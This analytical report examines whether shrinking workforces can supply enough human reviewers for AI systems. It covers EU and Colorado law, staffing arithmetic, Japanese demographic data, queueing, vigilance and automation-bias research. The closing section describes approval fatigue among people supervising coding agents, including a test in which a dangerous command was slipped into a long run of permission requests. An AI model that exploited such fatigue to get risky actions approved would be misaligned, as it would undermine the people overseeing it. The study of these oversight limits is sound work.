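# Human Oversight of AI in Societies with a Shrinking Workforce

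## Human oversight of AI and what the law asks of it

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks an automated system's output, or monitors the system as it runs and can intervene. Many laws and professional rules now require it, including for software that scores job applicants, refuses loans or takes down posts. The overseer might be a care worker who is alone at night on one floor of a nursing home. Each of the twenty residents sleeps on a sensor, and software turns the readings into alerts on the worker's phone when, for example, a resident sits up or leaves the bed. Many alerts need no response, but a few mean that someone is about to fall. The worker has to judge each one, usually by walking to the room, and she cannot check the other rooms while she is there.

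Her job title has nothing to do with AI, but she provides the human oversight on that floor. The arrangement probably works well with six alerts a night, but it may not with sixty, however good she is. The question is whether countries with a shrinking working-age population and a growing number of automated decisions will have enough people like her, with enough skill and time. The law is a sensible place to start because it creates much of the demand for such people and could, in principle, set how many are required.

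### The terms

A *reviewer* is anyone who does the checking, whatever their job title. This could be a nurse, a radiologist, a content moderator, or a recruiter looking at ranked applications.

A reviewer is *in the loop* when each decision needs their approval before it takes effect, as when a radiologist signs off every report that software drafts. A reviewer is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. The care worker is on the loop, because the software flags residents or leaves them unflagged without her approval, and she is less likely to notice those it leaves unflagged. The difference matters when staff are short, because a reviewer in the loop who falls behind causes a visible queue, whereas a system with a reviewer on the loop keeps running and nothing shows that the reviewer missed a chance to intervene.

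*Review capacity* is the hours of competent attention available for checking in a given period. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on institutions that receive more AI-written submissions than they can read, expresses the limit as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one output takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. In an invented example, the night shift brings sixty alerts that need six minutes each, or six hours in total. If the worker's other duties leave her five hours, either ten alerts go unanswered or each gets five minutes instead of six. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about how institutions behave, and real reviewers surely respond in less orderly ways, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

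The *reviewer-per-decision ratio* is the number of reviewers divided by the number of automated decisions or alerts they are responsible for, here one to sixty a night. It is a cruder measure than review capacity because it leaves out how long each item takes, but an inspector could determine it by counting.

*Meaningful oversight* is review by someone with the time, information, skill and authority to reach a different decision. Researchers break this down in different ways. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: a reviewer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (which an exhausted reviewer lacks) and the motivation to do the job well. The list doesn't name time, but a reviewer without it will struggle to know enough about any one case.

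In workshops, Faas and colleagues asked people with the right subject expertise to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. They told participants that university rules required a human check. Participants often tried to go through every answer one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, the company that develops a system (Article 14), and the deployer, the organisation that uses it (Article 26). Both articles concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam grading, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

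Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should prompt doubt. Awareness may not be enough, since a tired reviewer can know about this bias and still accept the output.

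Article 26 addresses staffing by requiring the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A regulator could plausibly read "support" to include enough colleagues and enough time per case, but the article specifies neither, and it expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. In an opinion piece, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody specifies who exactly the human overseer is. The complaint is fair up to a point, since Article 26 lists the qualities a reviewer must have but leaves the deployer to find one.

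Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before a deployer acts on it. Union or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work. The rule doubles the review work for every match but doesn't limit how many matches the same two people may handle in a day.

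None of this binds deployers yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

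Whether Article 22 covers a decision depends largely on how "solely" is read. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that token human involvement, such as a clerk pressing a button, does not take a decision outside the article. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score. A lender therefore cannot avoid Article 22 merely by placing an employee between the score and the refusal. Neither the guidance nor the judgment specifies how long that employee should spend on the review.

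Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a platform may remove a post by wholly automated means. If the user complains, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Small platforms are mostly exempt. "Supervision" is a looser word than "review", and on its plain wording one qualified employee might supervise a very large number of complaint decisions that software has mostly prepared. The article does not define when this stops counting as supervision.

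### Colorado: proving that the review was real

Colorado's law addresses how to show that a human reviewer did more than accept a machine's output, a problem the European texts mostly leave to guidance and courts. The state passed its first AI law in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, signed in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions in fields such as employment, housing, credit, insurance and health care. The Colorado General Assembly included employees and job applicants in the definition of a consumer, so they have the same rights as borrowers and tenants.

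Under the statute, a tool has material influence if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. This test is hard to apply because the influence occurs in the decision-maker's mind. A hiring manager who saw a score of 82 and then hired the candidate may sincerely believe that the score made no difference.

In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two versions of the Attorney General's proposed presumption for comment. Under both, a score, ranking or recommendation about an individual is presumed influential if the outcome agrees with it and either the decision-maker looks at it before or during the decision or it filters what the decision-maker sees. The deployer can then try to rebut the presumption, but the two versions treat rebuttal differently.

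Under one version, the decision mostly had to be independent of the output. The deployer could show that the decision-maker recorded a judgment before the score became available, never viewed the score, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade average. The alternative focused on the reviewer's work. The deployer would show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, reached an outcome consistent with that information, had the authority to decide on that basis, and understood the subject well enough to do so. This alternative would take much more labour because a knowledgeable person would have to read the file, whereas an employer could partly satisfy the first version by changing the order of screens in its software.

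The Attorney General adopted final wording on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text, which draws on both August lists. Acceptable evidence includes an independent review of substantial information other than the AI output, the authority to conduct that review, subject-matter expertise, and a decision that departed from the output. The adopted text also includes evidence that the person deciding "had the time reasonably necessary" for the review, which was in neither August list.

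In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager just hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer has no such evidence. Staney points out that employers bought these tools to help recruiters get through applications faster, and that this speed may now count against the employers.

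A successful rebuttal takes the decision outside the law's scope but does not settle whether anyone discriminated. California's rules, which start on the same day, have a similar exclusion. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only where a business decides without human involvement. The test for involvement does not address review time, but it requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

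Where a Colorado deployer cannot rebut the presumption, a person who gets an adverse decision can request a human review. The deployer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish, and AI "may not assist" in the review. Under the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the reviewer should be someone other than the original decision-maker, and not that person's subordinate, whenever feasible. The reviewer needs training, and an understanding of the subject that matches the seriousness of the harm. Upper management may not steer the reviewer, and the deployer must protect the reviewer from retaliation. The draft sets no minimum review time, but the deployer must keep a record with timestamps and a written justification, so an investigator might be able to work out how long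 each review took.

The amount of work in one request varies widely. In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer only has to check that the software worked properly and that the credit score was below the threshold. In another, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because of past violations, but the tenant has evidence that investigators cleared her of some of them, so the reviewer has to weigh that evidence. If the software malfunctioned and nobody can correct it, the reviewer has to decide the case afresh. A deployer planning its staffing would need to know the mix of simple and difficult requests, and nobody will have experience of that before January 2027.

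The ban on AI help will be hard to enforce as volumes grow. McClune recounts a report that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to grade answers from the company's models.

### Reviewers and minutes

Side by side, the duties are much more specific about the quality of the reviewer than about the quantity of review.

| Duty | Who reviews | Which cases | How long | How many staff |
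|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People with competence, training, authority and support | High-risk systems in use | No figure | Two per match for remote biometric identification; otherwise no figure |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person acting for the organisation; guidance adds authority and competence | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, when the person asks | Response due in one month, extendable by two; no minimum | No figure |
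| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Appropriately qualified staff, as supervisors | Users' complaints about moderation decisions | "Timely"; no minimum | No figure |
| Colorado, rebutting the presumption | The decision-maker, with expertise and authority | Decisions where the deployer disputes the AI's influence | The time "reasonably necessary" | No figure |
| Colorado, review on request | A trained person, independent where feasible (August draft) | Adverse decisions that AI materially influenced | Confirm in 10 days, finish in 45; no minimum | No figure |

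None of these laws sets a ratio of reviewers to decisions or a minimum time for a review. The only headcount they require is two people for biometric matches, and the only standard for how much time a reviewer needs is Colorado's "reasonably necessary". Some care homes and hospital wards do have minimum staffing ratios, but these count staff per resident or patient, so a home that installs sensors and triples the alerts on a floor has the same legal minimum as before.

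The existing time limits are all maximums, and they work against careful review when requests are numerous. Suppose a lender has one qualified reviewer, who can spend about 190 hours on reviews in any 45-day period. The reviewer could give an hour to each of 190 requests but only twenty minutes to each of 570, and the lender would meet its deadline in both cases. The lender also cannot control how many requests it receives. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted Colorado rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection, so they cover automated decisions about existing accounts.

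Under the AI Act, a deployer that is short of staff can spread its qualified reviewers across more work. The Act sets no staffing ratio, so a regulator would have to argue from the results that the reviewers lacked support or could not really oversee the system. This is much harder to prove than a breach of a fixed ratio, and the regulator would probably have to wait until something had gone wrong. Some critics conclude that oversight mandates give false assurance. Under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the deployer can automate the first decision, where the GDPR's exceptions allow it, and have staff review only the decisions people contest. This saves a great deal of labour because most people never complain, but errors that nobody contests are never reviewed.

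A staff shortage tends to have the same effect on deployers in Colorado. An employer whose recruiters lack the time for independent review cannot rebut the presumption, so the law covers its tool. The employer must then give a fuller and slower review to every rejected applicant who asks for one.

Enforcement looks gentle, at least at first. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and deployers get 60 days to cure a violation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the earlier law in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and a court order has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. The Attorney General's office has also indicated that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on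 behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. The Chamber is a business lobby and wanted a delay of at least a year, but its second objection has some merit. A cost estimate would have had to include a guess at how many reviewers the rules require.

Colorado's statute also limits the right to human review to what is "commercially reasonable". PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft listed seven factors to weigh, including the harm to the person, the deployer's size and capacity, the cost of the review, and "the availability of qualified reviewers". Under that draft, a shortage of reviewers is a reason to excuse the deployer from review, though the deployer would have to prove its case with specific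 evidence. The draft is stricter where a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need such as housing. In such a case, a landlord in a town with no qualified reviewer would still owe the tenant a review unless the landlord could show that a review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

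## How many reviewers are needed, and how many there will be

Before a deployer can say that it has too few reviewers, someone has to work out how many it needs. A short formula gives the number:

reviewers = (decisions × share reviewed × time per review) ÷ (hours per reviewer × share of hours spent reviewing)

The number of reviewers needed is the year's review work divided by the amount one person can do. An imaginary insurer's software decides 1,000,000 claims a year, and a person checks every decision. A proper check takes five minutes, so the year's work is about 83,300 hours. Each employee works 1,500 hours a year and spends 80% of them reviewing, because training, meetings and paperwork take the rest. That leaves 1,200 hours per person, so the insurer needs about 69 reviewers.

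The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the time per review. At the 15 seconds per answer that Faas and colleagues allowed in their grading workshops, fewer than four people could check all one million claims. If the insurer checked only one claim in ten, at five minutes each, it would need seven. If it checked every claim at five minutes each, but its reviewers had other duties and could spend only half their hours on reviews, it would need 111. A manager who wants a low number can assume quick reviews, and apart from Colorado's "reasonably necessary" standard, the law provides little to test that assumption against.

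The formula suits a reviewer in the loop, who handles cases one by one. A reviewer on the loop has to be present for as long as the system runs, however few decisions it makes. Watching one screen day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or a little over seven people working 1,200 hours each. The formula also uses yearly averages, so a workplace where cases arrive in bursts needs more people than the formula gives.

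Health planners already use a similar calculation. A Japanese government panel on nurse training and recruitment describes it in *看護職員の需要推計について* (2026), a paper on estimating demand for nurses. The planners multiply the present number of nurses per bed or patient by the number of beds or patients they expect. Their last projection, for 2025, gave totals of 1.88, 1.90 and 2.02 million nurses, a range of 140,000, depending on how much they assumed working conditions would improve.

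This method projects current staffing levels into the future. If nurses today have too little time to answer alarms properly, the forecast assumes they will still have too little. It also doesn't count time spent checking software separately.

### Growth rates and time per case

If the reviewing workforce grows at a yearly rate w and the number of decisions grows at a yearly rate d, the number of reviewers per decision changes by a factor of (1 + w) ÷ (1 + d) each year. When both rates are small, its growth rate is roughly w − d.

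Suppose the insurer's staff shrinks by 1% a year while the number of claims it decides grows by 20% a year. After ten years it has 63 reviewers for 6.2 million claims, and the time per claim has dropped from five minutes to about 44 seconds. Keeping it at five minutes would take 430 reviewers. With a constant staff of 69, the time would still drop to about 48 seconds, so the shrinking workforce accounts for less than five seconds of the more than four minutes lost per claim.

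The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates. Its last column shows how much of the fall is due to changes in staff and how much to changes in decisions, split in proportion to their logarithmic growth rates so that the two parts add up to the whole.

| Growth in decisions per year | Time per case after ten years, constant staff | Time per case after ten years, staff falling 1% a year | Part of the fall due to staff |
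|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 min | 4 min 31 s | All |
| 1% | 4 min 32 s | 4 min 6 s | Half |
| 5% | 3 min 4 s | 2 min 47 s | 17% |
| 20% | 48 s | 44 s | 5% |
| 50% | 5 s | 5 s | 2% |

The 1% row roughly describes care homes, if residents are counted as the "decisions". When staff fall by 1% a year and residents rise by 1%, staff per resident drops by 18% in ten years, and the shrinking workforce accounts for half of that drop. Demography matters a great deal here, and probably drives the rise in residents as well, but it hardly matters in the 20% row.

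Hiring more people is the obvious response, and Naito works out how long it lasts. Let s be review capacity divided by review load at the start, and g the yearly growth rate of the load. If capacity stays flat, the load exceeds it after t years:

t = ln(s) ÷ ln(1 + g)

Extra staff raise s, but the time until the load exceeds capacity grows only with the logarithm of s. If the load grows 30% a year, doubling capacity delays that point by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Adding a constant number of reviewers every year delays it further but doesn't prevent it. If capacity also grows by a percentage each year, the load overtakes it only if the load grows faster.

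The insurer's claims grow by 20% a year, so doubling the staff to 139 would cover another 3.8 years of growth, or 3.6 if the larger staff then shrank by 1% a year. If claims grew by 10% a year instead, the same extra staff would cover more than seven years.

Naito's argument applies to systems that anyone can submit to, such as patent offices and courts. It doesn't cover AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls the caseload and hiring may keep pace. A care home also controls how many residents it admits, but the number of alerts can rise much faster than the number of residents. A home that puts sensors under twenty beds could go from no alerts to sixty a night within a week without admitting anyone new.

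Some people worry that the workforce may shrink faster than AI deployment grows. That case would be a row above the 1% row in the table, where falling staff numbers would cause more than half of the lost time.

### How fast the workforce is shrinking

Japan had 75.1 million people aged 15 to 64 in 2020. The official projection is 62.1 million in 2040 and 45.4 million in 2070, according to *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), a set of slides on care technology from the health ministry (厚生労働省). The table compares this projection with Statistics Korea's 2023 projection, the United Nations' 2024 projection for China and the European Commission's 2024 report on ageing. The figures for China and the EU are rounded.

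| Place | Age group | Projected change | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 15–64 | Down 17% from 2020 to 2040, and 40% by 2070 | −0.9% to 2040, then −1.0% |
| South Korea | 15–64 | From 36.7 million in 2022 to 16.6 million in 2072 | −1.6% |
| China | 15–64 | Down by about a quarter from 2024 to 2050 | About −1% |
| European Union | 20–64 | Down by about a sixth from 2022 to 2070 | Between −0.3% and −0.4% |

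Even South Korea's rate, among the steepest anywhere, is below 2% a year.

The number of people in work may fall more slowly than the working-age population. In Japan it rose from about 64.5 million in 2000 to 67.5 million in 2023, according to a health ministry paper on care staffing. The working-age population shrank throughout that period, but more women took jobs and more people worked past 65. In its projection of employment by occupation, *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）について* (2026), Japan's economy ministry (経済産業省) expects the number in work to fall to about 63 million in 2040. That is a fall of about 0.3% a year, so the 1% in the worked example is on the pessimistic side for Japan's workforce as a whole.

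An individual occupation can also grow for a long time while a country's working-age population shrinks, as care work did in Japan. Japan had about 549,000 care workers in 2000 and 2.13 million in 2023, while the number of people certified as needing care or support rose from 2.44 million to 7.05 million. The number of care workers per certified person therefore rose by about a third, from one for every 4.4 people to one for every 3.3.

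The number of care workers fell for the first time in 2023, from 2.154 million to 2.126 million, or 1.3%, though one year doesn't make a trend. The government adds up prefectures' calculations from expected use of services, and estimates that 2.40 million workers will be needed in 2026 and 2.72 million in 2040. Getting from the 2022 figure to the 2040 one would take growth of 1.3% a year for eighteen years, about the same rate as the 2023 decline.

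Two Japanese prefectures show that care staffing can fall behind for different reasons. In Toyama, the number of care workers fell three years running, from 19,551 in 2021 to 18,721 in 2024, according to the prefecture (富山県). The number of elderly residents hardly changed over roughly the same period, so nearly all of the fall in staff per elderly person came from the loss of workers. Shiga Prefecture's (滋賀県) *介護人材の確保・定着・育成について*, a briefing on care staffing, projects that the need will rise from 21,300 workers in 2024 to 27,800 in 2040, while supply falls from 20,500 to 18,800. Supply would drop from 96% of the need to 68%, with about a quarter of the drop due to the loss of staff and the rest to growth in demand.

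The health ministry expects the working-age population to fall in almost every region by 2040, while the elderly population grows in the cities and shrinks in depopulated areas. A rural home may therefore lose staff and residents together, and its staff-to-resident ratio could seem adequate until the only qualified person on the night shift leaves.

About half of Japan's working nurses are 45 or older and will be in their sixties or older by 2040. The nursing panel's paper on supply, *看護職員の供給推計について* (2026), says the new projection has to allow for their retirement and for fewer young recruits. For health and welfare as a whole, the health ministry's annual white paper, *令和4年版厚生労働白書* (2022), estimated that Japan would need 10.7 million workers in 2040 but have 9.74 million. Meeting the need would take 18–20% of everyone employed in Japan, up from 12% in 2018.

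The World Health Organization projects a worldwide shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030. Most of the shortage is in low- and lower-middle-income countries, many of which have young and growing populations. Those countries have too few trained workers and funded posts, so their shortage would exist even if no country's working-age population were shrinking.

### How fast deployment is growing

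The formula requires the number of automated decisions that need review each year. No country has an official count, and the available substitutes are poor.

For care homes, the best evidence is a Japanese government survey of technology use. The health ministry reports that the share of residential and overnight facilities with monitoring devices such as bed sensors rose from 30.0% in fiscal 2022 to 47.2% in fiscal 2025, or about 16% a year. But the survey counts a home with one sensor the same as a home with a hundred, includes devices that use no AI, and does not record how many alerts the devices send. At the present pace, the share would reach 100% in about five years, and any further growth in alerts would have to come from more sensors per home or more alerts per sensor.

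In surveys by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, the share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20.0% in 2025, an increase of nearly half. A firm that uses AI to draft newsletters counts the same as a bank that uses it to score every loan applicant, so the number of decisions involving AI could have grown by far more or far less.

Counts of incoming documents are a closer measure of reviewers' work, although they cover people's submissions rather than automated decisions. Naito cites 82,188 patent applications to the Japan Patent Office in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. Researchers who began using language models posted between 23.7% and 89.3% more preprints, depending on their field and background. The patent figure covers a single month and the increase in preprints may be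 a one-time jump, so neither supports a yearly growth rate.

The 20% in the worked example is therefore an illustration. But we only need to know whether decisions are growing faster than about 1% a year, and even weak measures can settle that when they show growth of 16% or nearly 50%. For automated decisions as a whole, deployment currently appears to be growing faster than the workforce is shrinking. If review fails in insurance, lending or hiring over the next decade, the main reason will almost certainly be the number of decisions, and a country with a growing population would have the same problem a few months later.

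Demography matters much more where the number of cases rises and falls with the number of people, as with residents in a care home or patients on a ward. It would also matter more once a technology is in use everywhere and the number of alerts per person has stopped rising. It matters in small towns too, because a town that loses its only qualified reviewer loses all of its review capacity, whatever the national average.

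The two growth rates also affect each other, which the table doesn't show. In its 2026 white paper, Japan's health and labour ministry expects the labour shortage to worsen by 2040 and presents AI and other information technology as a way to raise productivity, according to the welfare newspaper Fukushi Shimbun (福祉新聞, *介護・障害福祉の生産性向上が重要 厚労白書で2040年を展望*, 2026). Under one current programme, the national and prefectural governments pay four-fifths of the cost when a care provider installs such technology. If care homes buy sensors because they can't hire staff, part of that 16% growth is an effect of the shrinking workforce.

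Subsidies can also speed up adoption suddenly. Japan has an online system through which care providers exchange care plans, though it makes no decisions and needs no reviewers. Only 10.2% of providers used it in December 2025, when the government was publicising new support payments that required them to join. By the end of May 2026 the share had risen to 45.1%, far faster than any workforce shrinks.

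### Whether automation frees enough reviewers

So far, the number of reviewers has moved in step with the workforce, but an employer can also move people into reviewing from other jobs. The natural objection to worrying about a shortage of reviewers is that automation makes such moves easy, because the software that increases the number of decisions also takes over the work of the people who used to make them.

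The objection is strong in terms of numbers. The economy ministry estimates that Japan could have about 4.4 million more clerical workers than it needs by 2040. If a tenth of that surplus became reviewers and each worked 1,200 hours a year, they could complete more than six billion five-minute reviews annually. The ministry expects no large labour shortage overall, because AI, robots and retraining would reduce the number of workers employers need.

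The objection also works inside a single firm, at least for a while. Suppose a clerk used to spend twenty minutes deciding a claim and now spends five minutes checking the software's decision. The same staff can properly check four times as many claims, which is enough for about seven and a half years if claims grow by 20% a year. There is no such spare capacity where people never did the work. A platform that starts scanning every post for banned images frees no staff, because no company ever paid people to look at every post.

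The surplus of 4.4 million is projected under one scenario and has not yet been observed. The projection draws on a model by Fukao, Matsuo and Yoshino, in *AI and Robotics Technology and Changes in Production Structure*, which estimates how far firms will replace human work as AI and robots become cheaper. It also assumes that domestic investment grows by 4% a year in nominal terms, against 0.7% in the base case, according to the economy ministry's slides on the projection, *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026). A simulation by Recruit Works Institute, the research arm of a recruitment company, assumes little economic growth and projects a shortage of 11 million workers in 2040.

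There is little sign so far that AI is freeing up workers. The OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs*, a chapter on Japan, finds no clear evidence that AI is significantly reducing the number of jobs. It adds that such losses may be rarer in Japan than elsewhere, because employers there tend to keep staff for the long term and are chronically short of workers. The objection still has some force, because a company that keeps its clerks after automating their work has experienced staff, and reviewing is an obvious job to give them.

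Those clerks would probably be good at it, too, if they reviewed the kind of decision they used to make. A former claims handler knows what a suspicious claim looks like. But many of the decisions most in need of review belong to other occupations. A claims handler can't check a scan for a radiologist, or tell from a resident's restlessness that she is in pain. The economy ministry's own figures show this mismatch, with the clerical surplus alongside shortages of about 3.4 million people able to put AI and robots to use and 2.6 million on-site workers, in jobs such as manufacturing, construction and services. Among graduates, the ministry expects about 800,000 too many from the humanities and social sciences and 1.2 million too few from the sciences.

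Only some kinds of review depend on location. A reviewer in Tokyo can read a loan file from anywhere in the country, but someone must be in the building to respond to a bed alarm. The ministry warns of mismatches between regions as well as occupations, so a clerk freed for review work may live far from the care home that needs her.

Even a potential care worker who lived nearby would have to accept below-average pay. Care workers in Japan earned an average of 313,600 yen a month in 2024, against 439,200 yen across all industries, according to national figures reproduced by Shiga Prefecture. The gap narrowed to about 106,000 yen in 2020 and has since widened to 125,600. *介護事業での人材確保実行策の検討状況* (2025), from the company research newsletter ARC WATCHING, puts the gap at 83,000 yen including bonuses, probably because it compares a different set of workers. The government's latest emergency support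 is worth at most 19,000 yen a month per care worker for six months, which would close less than a quarter of even the smaller gap.

Care providers could instead try to free the time among their existing staff. The Japanese government wants them to cut working hours by 20% through greater efficiency by 2040. If every provider did so, work that would have needed 2.72 million people would need about 2.18 million, almost exactly the number of care workers Japan had in 2022. Meeting the target would therefore only offset the projected shortage, and only if the workforce stopped shrinking. The health ministry also already plans to use the saved hours to reduce overtime and provide more paid leave, training and direct care. Any extra time for checking alerts would leave less for those purposes.

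## What happens to review when each person has more cases

The staffing formula uses yearly averages, but cases arrive unevenly, so delays become serious well before a reviewer's hours are full. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough estimate of when this happens.

### Delay, skipped cases or shorter reviews

In the simplest model, one reviewer takes cases in the order they arrive. They arrive at random, and the time each one needs also varies at random around an average. If she is busy for a share u of her time, then

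average wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × average review time

If each review takes five minutes and a reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a case waits 20 minutes on average before she starts on it. The average wait rises to 45 minutes when she is busy 90% of the time and to 95 minutes at 95%. She can clear a backlog only in her slack time, when she is free to respond to something unexpected, and at 95% she has three minutes of that per hour. At 100%, the queue grows without limit.

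These waits depend on the model's assumptions. They would be half as long if every review took exactly five minutes, and longer if cases came in bursts. The number of people sharing the queue matters even more. If ten reviewers share one queue and are each busy 90% of the time, the average wait is just over three minutes, because one of them is usually about to finish. An office of ten can therefore run close to its limit without the long waits that build up for the care worker alone on her floor.

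Suppose a lone reviewer at a lender spends five minutes on each loan file and is busy 80% of the time. If the number of files grows by 20%, she is busy 96% of the time, and the average wait for a review goes from 20 minutes to two hours. If the lender can't hire, it can accept the delay, have her skip one file in six to bring her workload back to 80%, or have her shorten each review to about four minutes and seventeen seconds to bring the wait back to 20 minutes.

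Spending 43 fewer seconds on each file seems harmless and eliminates 100 minutes of waiting, but she has to make a similar cut after every year of growth. Legal deadlines also push deployers toward shorter reviews, and a rule that a person must approve every decision prevents them from skipping cases. Long queues bring complaints and skipped cases leave gaps in the records, but a file looks the same whether the approval was hurried or careful.

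Patent offices provide some evidence that shorter reviews are laxer. A promotion can reduce the hours an examiner has for each application. Naito cites research in which examiners searched less and granted more patents after being promoted, and the patents they granted were less valid on average. A promotion changes more than the time allowance, so time may not explain the whole effect. Still, promoted examiners have more experience, which should make their work better.

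### Long watches, rare errors and trust in the machine

A reviewer on the loop may have no queue at all, but people are bad at keeping watch even when little is going on.

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied lapses in attention after the Royal Air Force asked how long radar operators could usefully watch a screen. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes an experiment in which servicemen sat alone for two hours and watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer moved two steps at once, and the men had to press a key. They missed about 16% of these double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. After that the miss rate rose only slightly, to about 28% in the last half-hour.

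Mackworth's figures don't apply directly to reading loan applications, which is more interesting than watching a dial. They matter most for jobs like monitoring a wall of sensor readings at night. His results suggest relieving the watcher after about half an hour, but a care home with one worker on the night shift has no second person to take over.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rarer. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Participants looked for a tool in pictures of overlapping everyday objects, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely found a tool gave up each search sooner.

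Part of this effect may come from people pressing a key too soon. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that it largely disappeared when people could go back and correct their last answer. Correction helped less in later experiments with harder pictures, so an "undo" button is worth having but probably won't solve the problem.

If Wolfe's miss rates applied to reviewing AI decisions, a reviewer checking 1,000 decisions with a 10% error rate would miss 16 of the 100 errors. If better software cut the error rate to 1%, she would miss 3 of 10, a larger share but far fewer errors, so the software would still be worth having. But if the organisation used it to make 10,000 decisions, there would again be 100 errors, and she would miss 30. Naito makes the more general point that failures increase if volume grows faster than the error rate falls.

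Automation bias adds to this, because the reviewer usually sees the machine's answer before forming her own. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it on students in a simple flight simulator in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Half the students had a computer aid that told them when an instrument needed attention. The aid was usually right, but it occasionally failed to report an event that the instruments clearly showed. Students with the aid missed 41% of those events, while students without it missed 3%. When the aid recommended something that contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they knew the instruments were reliable.

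The simulator experiment tested students rather than professionals with careers at stake, but radiologists reading mammograms with AI show a similar automation bias. The experiment had no shortage of time or staff, so this bias can occur even when caseloads are light. A busy reviewer has more reason to accept the AI's answer.

### Approval fatigue among people supervising software agents

The newest evidence comes mostly from programmers. Many now use coding agents, AI programs that write code and act on the user's computer, such as by running commands or deleting files. The agent often asks permission before it acts, and a programmer may get hundreds of these requests in a session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for the result, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

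Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports by far the largest experiment on how the number of cases affects review. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the company's coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

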